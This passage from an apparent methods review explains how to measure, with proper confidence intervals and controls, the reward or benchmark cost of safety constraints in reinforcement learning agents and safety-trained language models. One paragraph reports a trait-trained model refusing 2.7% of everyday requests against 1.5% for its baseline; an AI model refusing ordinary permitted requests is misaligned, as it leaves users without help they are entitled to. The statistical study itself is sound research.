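Above all, the experimenter has to fix the margin before anyone sees the results. An experimenter who knows that the upper limit is 2.84 can choose a margin of 14%, or 3.02, and pass. A dated plan that states the margin, the baseline and the analysis prevents this. If the planned number of runs would give an interval wider than the margin allows, the experimenter should add runs or report only the interval. Widening the margin to suit the number of runs would make the test pass, but it would not make a larger loss more acceptable.

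### Compliance is an estimate too

Most papers call a method safe if its average constraint cost is below the limit. That average comes from a few training runs, so it needs a confidence bound just as the return does. Suppose the five constrained agents have average constraint costs of 22, 27, 18, 20 and 23, with a limit of 25. Their mean is 22 and the standard error is 1.52. With a t multiplier of 2.13, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the mean is 25.2, so five runs don't quite establish that the method meets the limit. Ten runs with the same mean and spread would give a bound of 24.0.

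Another common summary is the number of runs that stayed within the limit. If all n runs comply, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true compliance rate is 0.05^(1/n). With five runs, the bound is 55%, because a method that complies 55% of the time would still produce five compliant runs in a row 5% of the time.

| Compliant runs | 95% lower bound on the compliance rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
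| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 50 of 50 | 94% |

Showing that at least 95% of runs comply takes 59 runs without a single failure.

The usual approximations are unreliable with only a few runs. Corazza and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard approximation for proportions, and get 92.9% to 100% when all 50 runs succeed. The exact two-sided method gives almost the same result. When there are only five runs and all succeed, however, the lower end is 57% with the Wilson interval and 48% with the exact method.

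These bounds also assume that the experimenter knows whether each run complied. If an agent's true mean constraint cost is 24 and its episodes have a standard deviation of 40, the average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 4 and exceeds a limit of 25 about 40% of the time. Counts of compliant runs can therefore change when someone repeats the experiment. Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of five agents on a simulated racing task with the same seeds and settings. At the last training epoch, four agents in the first set and three in the second were within the limit of 25. Averaged over the last ten epochs, the counts were four and five, which reversed the ranking of the two sets.

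### Averages, episodes and training

A method can meet a limit on average and still break it often. In separate tests of the first five racing agents, Tetteh and Fleming found a mean constraint cost of 22.1, but 16.8% of episodes exceeded the limit of 25 and 6.4% exceeded 100. A method can also break the limit on average while meeting it in most episodes. On a task where a simulated car has to reach a goal among obstacles, PPO-Lag averaged 36.1, although 79% of its episodes were within the limit. A user who cares about total wear on a machine needs the average, while one who cares about serious accidents needs the rate of bad episodes, with an interval that treats training runs as the unit.

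Both of these describe the finished agent. If training happens on a real machine, violations along the way matter as well. Tomilin and colleagues measure them with

cumulative violation = (1 / (d × T)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt,

where C(t) is the measured constraint cost per episode after t training steps, d is the limit and T is the length of training. The result is the average overshoot as a fraction of the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the constraint cost falls steadily from 75 to 25 over the first half of training, then stays at 20. The overshoot averages 25 in the first half and zero in the second, or 12.5 overall, so the cumulative violation is 0.5. The maximum in the formula prevents caution late in training from cancelling earlier violations.

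The experimenter should compute the violation measure for each run before averaging across runs. If the limit is 25 and one agent stays at 45 while another stays at 5, their average is exactly 25 and shows no violation, although the first agent exceeded the limit by 20 throughout.

Tomilin and colleagues computed the measure for four constrained methods at the easiest level. On Humanoid Velocity, all four met the limit at the end of training, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout, a difference that a table of final results would not show. P3O's average overshoot on this task was larger than the limit.

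Neither the average nor the cumulative violation distinguishes one long violation from many short ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that does, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). The calculation has three steps:

1. For each training episode, find the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
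2. For each batch of episodes collected between updates, keep the largest of these values.
3. Average over the batches in one third of training, or over only the worst 10% of them.

In a 50-step episode, eight consecutive unsafe steps give a value of 0.16, while eight unsafe steps with a longest run of three give 0.06.

Eckel and colleagues tested five methods on Circle2D, a set of small navigation tasks in which an agent earns more the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. On the hardest version, 11% of training steps were unsafe for both CPO and WCSAC, a variant of SAC that limits the average constraint cost of the worst half of episodes. But in the last third of training, the EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, so WCSAC's worst violations lasted much longer. CPO's batches held ten episodes and WCSAC's held one. Taking the maximum over more episodes tends to raise the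 EMCC, so the real difference may be larger.

An agent can have a low EMCC and still violate its constraint. On the same task, a TRPO agent with a Lagrange multiplier had the lowest value, 0.19, because it took a short route through the forbidden circle. Its final constraint cost was 9, above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading the EMCC together with the constraint cost curve.

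All of these measures also improve when the agent does less. Tetteh and Fleming's reward bonus appeared to reduce catastrophes on the hardest MetaDrive setting. With the bonus, 28.6% of episodes there had no constraint cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for plain PPO-Lag, so some of the improvement may come from cars that hardly drove. On the racing task, no agent completed any of the route's seven stages in 1,000 episodes. Across six methods, mean constraint cost had a correlation of 0.99 with progress, so the methods that looked safest were mostly the ones that moved least.

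A non-inferiority test also has to use returns that exclude any bonus. Tetteh and Fleming's training logs include the bonus in the return, so the five racing agents appear to earn 31.8. Without the bonus, they earned 0.06, about the same as the 0.055 earned by PPO-Lag agents with matching settings. A test on the logged returns would have passed easily, but it would have measured little except the bonus.

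### Selecting runs or methods for being safe

Some experimenters drop the runs that broke the safety limit and compare returns among the rest. This biases the estimated performance cost whenever unsafe runs earn more or less than safe ones, even though nobody would deploy an unsafe agent.

Suppose unconstrained agents earn an average reward of 22. Of ten constrained runs, eight stay within the safety limit and earn 20 each. The other two exceed the limit, either by taking higher-reward shortcuts through the hazards or by getting stuck in a hazard.

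| | Unsafe runs earn 30 | Unsafe runs earn 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return of all ten runs | 22 | 16 |
| Performance cost, all ten runs | 0 | 6 |
| Performance cost, compliant runs only | 2 | 2 |

Dropping the unsafe runs gives the same wrong answer in both cases. The return comparison should include every run, and the safety result should include the two failures. A team that trains several agents and deploys only a compliant one can measure that procedure instead, but it must allow the same selection in the unconstrained arm and recheck the chosen agent's constraint cost in new episodes.

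Leaving out unsafe episodes causes the same bias. *SB-TRPO*, which aims for no violations at all, reports a "safe reward" that averages over every episode but counts any episode with a violation as zero. On level 2 of Point Goal, FOCOPS had a safe reward of 2.2 with 34% of episodes free of violations, and the new method had 1.6 with 68%. Dividing each safe reward by the share of safe episodes gives the average return in those episodes alone, about 6.5 for FOCOPS and 2.4 for the new method. Counting only safe episodes would therefore have made FOCOPS look almost three times as good as the new method, while hiding that two thirds of its episodes were unsafe.

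Scoring violations as zero works badly when returns are negative. On the same task, CPO's average return was −1.5, but its safe reward was −1.3 because an unsafe episode counted as zero, which was better than a typical safe one.

Papers often select whole methods in a similar way in their results tables. Tomilin and colleagues award a "win" on each task to the method with the highest return among those whose mean constraint cost is below 25. *SB-TRPO* marks the best safe reward only among methods with at least 50% safe episodes. PPO-Lag missed that threshold on Point Goal with 47%, but the standard deviation over five runs was 13 points, so the standard error was about 6. PPO-Lag could easily have met the threshold in another five runs.

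When a table compares many methods, some may appear to meet the safety limit by luck. Suppose seven methods all have a true mean constraint cost of 27, and each estimate has a standard error of 2. Each method has a 16% chance of appearing to meet a limit of 25, and if the estimates are independent, the chance that at least one does is 70%. If breaking the limit brings extra reward, a method that passes by luck may well have the highest return among those labelled safe.

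Something like this happened on the third of the four Circle2D tasks. Eckel and colleagues highlight the method with the best mean return among those whose mean constraint cost over three runs is within the limit of 5. WCSAC meets the limit with a mean constraint cost of 3.49 and has the best return, −11.56. But they explain that some of its runs ignored the forbidden circle and the others had no constraint cost. A mean of 3.49 fits one run with a constraint cost of about 10.5 and two with none. If the unsafe run earned about −4.2, as the TRPO agents did by going straight through the circle, then the two safe runs averaged about −15.2. SAC-LB, a variant of SAC with a penalty that grows near the limit, had a better return of −14.15 with no constraint cost, so WCSAC apparently ranked first because of its unsafe run.

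### Both parts must pass

For a joint claim about reward and safety, the experimenter tests the two parts separately and accepts the claim only if both pass. The upper bound on the performance cost must be below the margin, and the upper bound on the constraint cost must be below the limit. The five pairs pass the return test with a margin of 3.24, but if their constraint costs were the five in the example above, the joint claim would fail because the upper bound of 25.2 exceeds the limit.

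Requiring both tests to pass needs no correction for multiple testing. If the claim is false, at least one part is false, and the test of that part passes at most 5% of the time. However, requiring both lowers power. If each test has an 80% chance of passing when the claim is true, both pass 64% of the time if they are independent. That chance can drop to 60% if the runs that earn more also take more risks. Raising each test's power to 90% takes about a third more runs and brings the chance that both pass back to about 80%.

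Averages can also satisfy both conditions when no agent does. Suppose ten matched pairs give five agents that each have a loss of 4 and a constraint cost of 10, and five that each have no loss and a constraint cost of 38. The mean loss is 2, below a margin of 2.16, and the mean constraint cost is 24, below the limit of 25. Yet the first five agents all exceed the margin, and the other five all exceed the limit. The number of runs that meet both conditions, here zero out of ten, should appear beside the two averages.

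This example also shows why a bootstrap of joint results has to keep each run's return and constraint cost together. The experimenter draws whole pairs with replacement, so each draw includes both agents' returns and the constrained agent's constraint cost. In the example, the mean loss meets the margin in 62% of resamples and the mean constraint cost meets the limit in 62%, but both do in only 25%. Drawing returns and constraint costs from different runs would raise that joint figure to 39%, because it would combine the bold agents' returns with the cautious agents' constraint costs. The two separate tests don't need joint resampling, but any statistic that combines return and safety does.

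### Many tasks, methods and limits

Whether multiple tests need a correction depends on the claim. "Safe with an acceptable loss on all eight tasks" requires every task to pass, so it needs no correction, but this requirement lowers statistical power. If each of eight independent tasks has an 80% chance of passing, all eight pass only 17% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires a 97% chance on each task, which takes nearly twice as many runs.

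Averaging over tasks is more practical for the return but makes no sense for the constraint limit, because a constraint cost of 5 on one task doesn't compensate for 45 on another, even though the average is 25. A reasonable joint claim for a benchmark is that the mean performance cost is below the margin and the constraint cost on each task is below that task's limit.

A correction for multiple tests is necessary when the experimenter will report whichever results pass. Seven methods on eight tasks at three limits make 168 non-inferiority tests. If every true loss were exactly at the margin, about four tests would pass at the 2.5% level by chance. Holm's procedure limits the chance of any false pass to 5% and is never less powerful than the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. With p-values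 of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass, whereas Bonferroni uses 0.017 for every test and would pass only the first.

With few runs, correcting for multiple tests may leave no significant results. Tetteh and Fleming report eight permutation tests on the racing task, six of which compare five runs with three. The smallest possible p-value for those six is 1/56, or 0.018, while a Bonferroni correction for eight tests requires 0.006. Six of the eight tests reached their smallest possible p-value when each run was averaged over its last ten epochs, but only three did when only the last epoch was used. Choosing which epochs to use is another form of multiple testing unless the experimenter does it in advance.

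Tightening the cost limit cannot raise the best possible return, so the limits have a natural order for testing. The experimenter can plan to test a limit of 35 first, then 25, then 15, and stop at the first failure. Each test can use the full error rate without inflating the overall rate, because a later test counts only if all the earlier ones passed.

### Claiming a gain

A safety mechanism can raise the return, for instance by narrowing the search for a good policy. Once a mechanism has passed the non-inferiority test, the experimenter can use the same confidence interval to test for a gain, without a further correction for multiple testing. The data support a gain if the upper end of the interval for the performance cost is below zero.

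As with any comparison of returns, that interval means little unless the experimenter tuned both arms equally and computed it from fresh runs.

An unequal baseline can also reverse a safety result. Five racing agents trained with Tetteh and Fleming's method had catastrophes in 8.0% of episodes. PPO-Lag agents with matching training settings had them in 2.5%, while PPO-Lag agents that made a quarter as many passes over each batch of data and started with a different multiplier had them in 18.3%. The new method therefore looks worse than the matched PPO-Lag agents but much better than the others. Only two PPO-Lag runs had matching settings, so neither comparison settles which method is safer.

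The largest gain in CRAX, on level 2 of Point Goal, is a useful test of these requirements. FOCOPS earned 73.3 and PPO earned 30.0, with ten runs each. Even if the standard deviation between runs were 20 for both algorithms, the interval for the gain would be about 24 to 62, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that the constraint caused the gain, because FOCOPS also differs from PPO in other ways and a better-tuned PPO might close much of the gap.

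The evidence for the safety half of the claim is even weaker. FOCOPS had a mean constraint cost of 24.6, only 0.4 below the limit of 25. If the standard deviation between runs were just 2, the upper confidence bound on the mean from ten runs would be 25.8, which is above the limit. If the true mean were 24.6, it would take about 155 runs to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 25.

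## Safety training of language models, where runs are scarce

Few developers could train a large language model even ten times for one comparison, and many published comparisons rely on one run per arm. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so in reinforcement learning terms the model is the policy and each token is an action. A grader scores the finished answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is a model trained on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is a program that checks the answer, for example by running the code the model wrote.

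The safety mechanism can be an extra term in the reward, a constraint on harmful answers, or a further stage of training on safety data. Experimenters usually measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. The performance cost is then the drop in benchmark score.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of it, in 2021. Young (2026) summarises later work in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*. Ouyang and colleagues reported small losses on language tasks after RLHF in 2022. In 2024, Lin and colleagues measured how task performance fell as models scored better on alignment, and got the best compromise by averaging the model's weights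 from before and after RLHF. "Safety tax" is a newer name for the loss in models trained to reason at length before answering.

Some definitions of the safety tax rule out the possibility that safety training improves performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the tax, counts a drop in reasoning score as tax and a rise as zero. Like the optimality gap, this measure ignores gains, so noise makes the average tax positive even when safety training changes nothing. A signed performance cost doesn't have this bias because it counts gains as negative.

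Young defines the tax rate geometrically, treating safety and each capability as directions in the model's internal representation. The rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space of capability directions. With one capability at an angle of 60 degrees to safety, the rate is 0.25. At 90 degrees it is zero, and safety can improve without affecting the capability. The theory also allows a negative tax, where a change that improves a capability also improves safety. It assumes that models represent safety and capabilities as linear directions, and researchers still need to measure benchmark scores.

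### Questions, answers and training runs

A benchmark score is uncertain for three reasons. The questions are a sample of those the experimenter could have asked. The model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. And another training run would produce a different model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first two data noise and prediction noise. With n training runs, N questions and K answers from each model to each question, the variance of an arm's mean score is roughly

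σ_run²/n + σ_question²/N + σ_answer²/(nNK).

As with extra evaluation episodes, extra questions and answers leave the first term unchanged.

Suppose a model that always picks its most likely token answers 762 of 1,000 questions correctly. The standard error is √(0.762 × 0.238/1,000), or 1.35 points, so the 95% interval is 73.6% to 78.8%. With 10,000 questions, it would narrow to less than a point on each side. Neither interval accounts for how much the score would change if someone trained the model again.

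Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, ran the same training three times, changing only the seed, to teach a model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. The three resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. If the first had been the arm without safety training and the second the arm with it, the difference caused by the seed would have looked like a performance cost of 7.5 points. That is more than three standard errors from zero when the standard error is calculated in the usual way, from variation across the questions. These runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so reinforcement learning runs may vary more or less.

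The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points. At that value, the sample-size formula gives about 11 runs per arm to detect the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Neither number of runs was feasible. The standard deviation is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

A training seed can move the score this much because it affects many questions at once. In the low-scoring run, the logic score fell by about 20 points and the model failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. Wang points out that when a model samples its answers independently, the variance of the total score is the sum of the variances on single questions. With training seeds, that sum is wrong because the changes on different questions are correlated.

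### Repeated evaluations are not repeated training

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of seeds in reasoning benchmarks, tested nine released models with 20 random seeds each. It retrained none of them, so the seeds changed only the models' answers. Scores varied most on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. A score on 30 independently answered questions can't have a standard deviation much above 9 points, so the upper figure is probably the range of scores instead. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, a single evaluation can't show a small loss in performance. Running the same model on a different computer cluster also changed its score by up to 8 points.

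Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, running each one ten times on AIME'24. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, scored 28.7 with a standard deviation of 4.8. Open-RS2 scored 31.3 ± 7.7 and DeepScaleR 37.0 ± 6.6. The intervals for the gains are about −3.5 to 8.7 points for Open-RS2 and 2.8 to 13.8 for DeepScaleR. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. The re-test makes a gain that large on AIME'24 unlikely, but a gain of 5 points remains possible.

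These intervals describe one trained model of each kind on 30 particular questions. They support the conclusion that DeepScaleR is better than its starting model at those questions, but a second run of the same training could do better or worse. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds on small benchmarks, which addresses only the uncertainty from sampled answers.

### Pairing by question

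Both arms normally answer the same questions, so the experimenter can compare them question by question. Suppose the baseline gets 760 of 1,000 questions right and the safety-trained model gets 730. On 90 questions only the baseline is right, and on 60 only the safety-trained model is right. On the other 850 they are both right or both wrong. The difference is 3 points, and its paired standard error is

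√(90 + 60 − 30²/1,000)/1,000 = 0.0122, or 1.22 points.

The paired interval for the performance loss is 0.6 to 5.4 points, which is evidence of a loss because it excludes zero. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would leave the result unclear, with an interval of −0.8 to 6.8 points.

Averaging several answers to each question can narrow the interval further. For two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that a difference must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test with one answer per question. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps because the paired difference usually varies more with the randomness of answers than with the choice of questions.

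The paired interval supports a claim about these two models on questions like these, but not about safety training, because another pair of runs could give a different result. If the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point in each arm, the standard error rises from 1.22 to 1.87, and the interval becomes −0.7 to 6.7. If the standard deviation is 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment, the interval is −9.4 to 15.4. With one run per arm, the experimenter can't estimate that standard deviation from the data and has to get it from another source.

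Wang also applied the paired test to models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences appeared more often than expected by chance on one question-answering benchmark, NQ, and less often on another, HellaSwag. A low p-value from a paired test can therefore indicate a difference between two models trained with the same method.

### A loss in reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the term, measured a performance loss after fine-tuning released reasoning models with 32 billion parameters for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. It used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with the same single sentence of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning before the refusal. The paper reports one result for each combination of model and dataset, with no repeat runs or uncertainty intervals.

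The model s1.1-32B averaged 63.4 over three benchmarks before safety training, 32.5 after DirectRefusal and 56.3 after SafeChain. The share of harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts fell from 60.4% to 0.8% with DirectRefusal and to 30.8% with SafeChain. The loss in benchmark score after DirectRefusal is far too large to come from the choice of questions. The 7.1-point loss after SafeChain is less certain, because AIME'24 has a third of the weight in the average. The model went from 12 correct answers to 9 on that benchmark, which accounts for 3.3 of the 7.1 points.

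With SafeChain, the performance cost on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, varied between models:

| Model | GPQA before and after | Performance cost | Harmful answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 and 51.5 | 7.1 | 60.4% and 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6 and 54.5 | 1.0 | 50.7% and 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5 and 41.4 | 8.1 | 29.5% and 30.5% |

The scores are consistent with a test of 198 questions, so each of these losses has an unpaired interval of about ±10 points. None of the three is significant alone. If the loss for LIMO32B is real, it came with no gain in safety, because the model gave slightly more harmful answers after fine-tuning. That suggests some of the loss came from fine-tuning itself and would have occurred with 1,000 harmless examples too.

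A control arm trained on harmless examples of the same length would separate the two explanations. This matters especially for DirectRefusal, which teaches the model to stop reasoning after one sentence, because learning that habit from harmless questions might lower mathematics scores just as much. The evidence on short reasoning is mixed, since *Mitigating Safety Tax* cites work in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. Huang and colleagues also contradict the SafeChain team's earlier report that training on SafeChain improved reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues caution that their results might not carry over to safety training by reinforcement learning.

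### A gain from training on beneficial traits

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, used reinforcement learning and a better-matched baseline. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained one model on OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks. They trained a second on the same mixture, but replaced 5% of it with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. Both runs started from the same model and used the same amount of computing. The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of alignment, safety and health.

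It also scored higher on all four capability measures, so every estimated performance cost was negative. The next table compares these results with those for s1.1-32B. The intervals for *Safety Tax* are calculated from the number of questions and assume that the two sets of answers are independent. The last column gives the smallest standard deviation between training runs at which the 95% interval would reach zero.

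| Comparison | Performance cost, points | Interval without training-run uncertainty | Spread between runs that would bring the interval to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, three benchmarks | 30.9 | 23 to 39 | 15 |
| SafeChain, three benchmarks | 7.1 | −2 to 16 | Already includes zero |
| Beneficial traits, SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | −7.1 | −9.4 to −4.8 | 2.4 |
| Beneficial traits, GPQA | −4.7 | −7.1 to −2.2 | 1.4 |
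| Beneficial traits, HMMT (mathematics) | −4.8 | −10.7 to 1.1 | Already includes zero |
| Beneficial traits, instruction following | −1.2 | −5.9 to 3.5 | Already includes zero |

(The starting model in *Safety Tax* was a fixed download, so only one arm of that comparison would change in a repeat. In the OpenAI study both would.)

No plausible spread between training runs would explain the DirectRefusal result, but its cause is uncertain because there was no control arm. For the beneficial traits, the main text describes one model in each arm, and the error bars in its plots show variation across samples, not training runs. A spread of 1.4 points between runs would be enough to make the GPQA gain indistinguishable from chance. Some published spreads are smaller than that, and some are much larger.

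One of the study's controls gives indirect evidence that the spread between runs was small. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. On ten evaluations of alignment and health, this model didn't differ significantly from the baseline, whereas the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. If scores varied a lot between runs, the third model would probably have differed from the baseline on at least one evaluation. A similar control on the four capability benchmarks would provide the same kind of evidence for those scores.

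The paper heads these results "No evidence of capability degradation", which is a weaker claim than evidence of no degradation. With a non-inferiority margin of 2 points, GPQA, HMMT and SWE-Bench Pro would pass for these two models, but instruction following would not, because its interval allows a loss of 3.5 points from a baseline of 16.4, about a fifth of the score. The trait-trained model also refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the baseline, an increase that science and programming benchmarks don't measure.

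### Refusals, formats and answer budgets

The way a benchmark counts refusals can determine whether safety training appears to lower performance, raise it or leave it unchanged. Suppose a baseline model attempts all 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. After safety training, the model declines 100 questions, 30 of which the baseline got right, and its other answers don't change. Its accuracy over all questions falls from 60% to 57%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempts rises from 60% to 63.3%. On the 900 questions that both models attempt, their accuracy is the same.

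Reinforcement learning for reasoning can change the number of refusals dramatically. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a position paper, use the term "RLVR tax" for side effects of training on checkable tasks, such as overconfidence and weaker instruction following. They compared released models on factual questions:

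| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Supervised reasoning model, 32B | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| RL reasoning model, 32B | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Shared questions are those that every model of the same size attempted, and calibration error measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning models attempted nearly every question and were no more accurate on the shared ones. DeepSeek-R1, however, was more accurate and better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3. Each row is one released model, and models within a family differ in more than one training step, so the table can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Refusals fell by almost the same amount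 in the supervised model, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the tax isn't unique to RLVR.

They also warn against giving the two arms different numbers of attempts. A model that gets a question right 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts. Scoring one arm on any success in five attempts and the other on a single attempt would create a 53-point difference between identical models.

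Repeating the training doesn't correct a scoring error. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a loss of 3.0 points on commonsense questions in all 12 of their fine-tuned models. When they repeated the questions with a restricted answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The models had often been able to answer correctly but had not given the answer in the form that the scoring program expected.

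### Reports of little or no trade-off

Several methods aim for almost no loss of performance. According to Young's summary, Niu and colleagues restrict safety updates to directions that shouldn't affect general capabilities, and report losses under 1% on most benchmarks and up to 2.67% in mathematics and programming. Mou and colleagues limit the safety update to a small number of directions and report losses of at most 1%.

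Confirming a loss that small takes a large experiment. An interval of ±1 point at 75% accuracy needs about 7,200 questions if the paired difference varies about as much as a single model's score, which Wang finds is typical. Detecting a 1-point loss also takes about 17 training runs per arm if the standard deviation between runs is 1 point. With a single run on a few hundred questions, the measured loss could be below 1 point when the true loss is 3 points, or 3 points when the method has no effect.

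*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) examines the reverse question of whether training for capability makes a model less safe. It reports that RLVR improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety on five sets of adversarial prompts, and it derives conditions under which safety doesn't decline. This counts against the idea that any improvement in capability must reduce safety. But both of its comparisons are between models before and after reasoning training, so they can't show how much a safety mechanism would reduce performance. The result is compatible with the losses in *Safety Tax*, where the extra training was on refusals.

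### Substitutes for repeated large runs

One option is to repeat the comparison at small scale, where 20 runs per arm may be feasible, and train the large model once in each arm. The small runs show whether the effect is consistent and estimate the spread, but both the effect and the spread can change with model size. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code with reinforcement learning, the standard deviation over three runs was about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most 0.5 at 32 billion. Young's theory predicts that part of the alignment tax shrinks in larger models and part remains. If that prediction, which still needs testing, is correct, a small model would overstate the loss.

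A team can also run several branches from one checkpoint, repeating only the final stage of training. *MLToolBench* (2026) did this with a 35-billion-parameter model that builds machine-learning programs. Three runs with a reward for the outcome alone succeeded on 44%, 42% and 43% of unfamiliar tasks, and three runs with the SPICE method succeeded on 48%, 47% and 49%. The difference is 5 points, with a t interval of about 2.7 to 7.3. Three branches per arm were enough to detect this difference because the runs varied so little. However, results from branches of a single checkpoint apply only to that checkpoint.

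An experimenter who has no repeat runs can use a spread from published work. Two more sources indicate the range. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an image that accompanies the prompt, and *LODESTAR* (2026) trains a component that adjusts the prompts of an otherwise unchanged model.

| Source | Training | Standard deviation over three runs, points |
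|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, 32B | Up to 0.5 |
| *LODESTAR* | Reinforcement learning of prompts | 0.5 |
| *MLToolBench* | Reinforcement learning, 35B | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| *ART*, four tasks | Reinforcement learning of an image, 0.8B | 1.7 to 3.1 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised fine-tuning, 36B | 4.4 |
| *ART*, tool-use task | Reinforcement learning of an image, 0.8B | 7.4 |

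The values differ by a factor of about 15, and each comes from only three runs. A borrowed value is therefore most useful for checking whether a conclusion holds across a range of spreads, as in the last column of the table of losses and gains. The spread must also come from runs with different seeds. *LODESTAR* reports that repeating a run with the same seed changed the score by only 0.1 points.

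Models that a team has already trained for other purposes can sometimes serve as repeat runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew most of their conclusions about accuracy after seeing how much the seed mattered, but kept one, a 6.9-point effect of adding a second training phase. They had 15 separately trained models to test it on, and a permutation test gave p = 0.0008. A safety team could likewise pool all its experimental models and compare those trained with a safety reward to those trained without one. Other differences between the models add noise, and they bias the estimate if, for example, the team mostly added the safety reward to its newer and better recipes.

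The easiest substitute for more training runs is to limit the claim to the models tested. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) states that each configuration was trained once and that its paired intervals "do not describe variation across training runs". This is enough for a developer choosing which of two finished models to release, because users will interact with one of those models, not an average of all the models the method might have produced. A developer deciding whether to use the same safety training on the next model also needs to know how much the results vary across runs.

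## Reporting the result and reading other people's

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to submit a checklist about their experiments with every paper. The checklist covers part of what a reader needs to judge a performance cost, but it applies to all of machine learning and has no items on safety limits or matched baselines. Papers on safe reinforcement learning vary widely in what else they report.

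### What the norms require

The reproducibility checklist became mandatory for submissions in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that authors answered yes, no or not applicable to each item, once at submission and again for the final version. The statistical items were a clear definition of the measure reported, clearly defined error bars, and results with both an average and a measure of variation. A paper could have satisfied all three with a mean and standard deviation from two training runs.

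Under the 2026 rules, NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Authors have to justify each answer in a sentence or two, but they may answer "no" for a good reason. One of the conference's examples is that error bars would take too much computing time. Under the guidelines, authors should also make claims that match their results and acknowledge when they did only a few runs. A paper with one run per arm can therefore comply.

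Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, criticises the growth of the statistical questions. In 2021 the only one was whether authors had reported error bars, for example across random seeds. The 2023 version added other information about statistical significance. Recht considers the 2021 question reasonable because it checks whether a result is stable. His example of a wildly variable result is reinforcement learning in a robotics simulator, where most experiments on safety constraints take place.

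For reinforcement learning specifically, Agarwal and colleagues recommend stratified bootstrap intervals, performance profiles and the interquartile mean. They advise against significance tests because readers take a non-significant result to mean no effect, and because even a trivial effect becomes significant with enough data. Comparing an interval with a margin fixed in advance avoids both problems. Their preference for the interquartile mean does not carry over to performance costs, because the interquartile mean can discard the losses that matter.

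Patterson and colleagues call an algorithm "fully specified" once every hyperparameter has a value. A performance cost is always measured between two fully specified algorithms, so a paper has to list the hyperparameter values for both.

### Do authors comply?

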